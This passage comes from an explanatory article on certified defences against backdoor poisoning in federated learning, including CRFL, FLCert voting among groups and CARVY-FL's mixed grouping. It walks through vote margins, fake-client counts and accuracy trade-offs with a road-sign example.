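where $\sigma$ is the noise in the round of the attack, $p$ is each attacker's weight in the average, $\gamma$ is the factor by which it enlarges its update, and $q$ is the poisoned share of its training data. Doubling the number of attackers therefore halves the radius. The server can compensate with more noise, but that makes the model less accurate.

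The proof covers only a narrow kind of attack. All attackers must attack only once, in the same round, and train honestly before and after. Their triggers must be small, and the proof assumes a simple type of model, so Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on logistic regression instead of a deep network. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single malicious client can break the defence with a different attack. The ASR against CRFL was 99% in the long EMNIST simulations, but those attacks were repeated, so the proof does not apply to them.

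CRFL's guarantee doesn't apply to fake clients either. It compares training on an attacker's original data with training on the same data after poisoning, and a fake client has no original data to compare against.

### Voting among separate models

FLCert offers a guarantee that does not depend on the method of attack. The server divides clients into separate groups, trains one model per group, and classifies each image by a vote among the models. A malicious client can affect only its own group's model.

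Suppose the carmaker trains 11 models, and on a certain image eight vote "stop" and three vote "speed limit". If an attacker takes control of one of the eight, "stop" loses a vote and "speed limit" gains one, so the lead shrinks by two:

| Corrupted groups | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

Corrupting any two groups cannot change the answer, but corrupting three could. In general, $m$ malicious clients cannot change an answer that leads by at least $2m$ votes, or $2m+1$ if a tie would go to the rival label. The certified accuracy for $m$ malicious clients is the share of test images that the models classify correctly with at least that lead.

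The guarantee treats a group as lost once it contains a single malicious client. This makes scattered fakes much more dangerous than the same number in one group. FLCert assigns clients to groups by a scrambled version of their user ID, which amounts to random assignment. For the vote of 8 to 3, the effect of random assignment is:

| Fake clients | Average number of groups with a fake | Chance that fakes can reverse the answer |
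|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 of 11 | 25% |
| 5 | 4.2 of 11 | 73% |
| 10 | 6.8 of 11 | 99% |
| 20 | 9.4 of 11 | Practically 100% |

These figures assume the worst case, where one fake client fully controls its group's model. A group could use a robust aggregation rule to make that harder, but the guarantee does not depend on this. Eleven groups offer no useful guarantee against the 20 fakes among 100 clients in the example threat model.

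Splitting clients into more groups makes it possible to tolerate more attackers. With 500 groups and 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, FLCert reached a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST. An earlier version in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), which let groups overlap, reached 88% with 20 malicious clients. But splitting 1,000 clients into 500 separate groups leaves an average of only two clients in each. Two clients may be enough to train a model to recognise handwritten digits, but probably not road signs in rain and snow.

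A large system can use bigger groups. A million cars could form 1,000 groups of 1,000, and up to 499 malicious cars could not then change the outcome of a unanimous vote. This is enough if 0.01% of the cars, or 100, are malicious. At 0.1%, however, 1,000 randomly assigned attackers would reach about 632 groups, which is a majority. Because the guarantee holds only up to a fixed number of malicious clients, whatever their share, it is useful only if the operator also limits how many fake clients can join.

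### Better groups and their cost

Random groups work badly when clients hold very different data, because a group may contain no images of some classes. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds groups that are as mixed as possible. Each client first trains for one pass through its data, and the server uses the resulting updates to sort clients by type. It then spreads the clients of each type across the groups.

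The simulation had 100 clients in 20 groups, and each client had only two of the ten MNIST digits. With 50 training images per client, accuracy without malicious clients was about 90% for both mixed and random groups. Certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients when the groups were mixed, but only with up to two when they were random. With nine malicious clients, it was above 60% for mixed groups. An ordinary federated model had a certified accuracy of nearly zero with a single malicious client.

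Nakada and colleagues also ran a real backdoor attack with enlarged updates. With eight malicious clients, mixed groups lowered the ASR by about 50% on MNIST compared with random groups. With 10 or 11, mixed groups sometimes did worse than random ones. The test placed each attacker in a different group, so the attackers were in at least half of the 20 groups. Ten randomly assigned attackers would have been in only 8.7 groups on average.

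Fake clients might cause this worst case without trying. If they all train on the same shadow dataset, their first updates may look alike, and the server may take them for one type of client. CARVY-FL would then place each fake client in a different group. Nakada and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate their updates to influence the grouping, but did not test fake clients that share a dataset.

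Voting also has drawbacks when nobody attacks. Each model learns from only a fraction of the clients, and every extra group makes that fraction smaller. Nakada and colleagues added up certified accuracy over increasing numbers of attackers. On MNIST, with 500 images per client, the total was 419 for ten groups, 853 for 20 and 220 for 50. Attackers have too much influence when there are too few groups, and each model has too little data when there are too many. Each car would also have to run every model on every image, or send the image to a server that does.

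A stable vote can still be wrong. The guarantee covers a stop sign with a yellow square only if the honestly trained models vote for the correct label by a large enough margin. An optimised trigger that fools most of those models makes the vote wrong even if no client is malicious, so the carmaker should count the votes on triggered images as well as ordinary ones.
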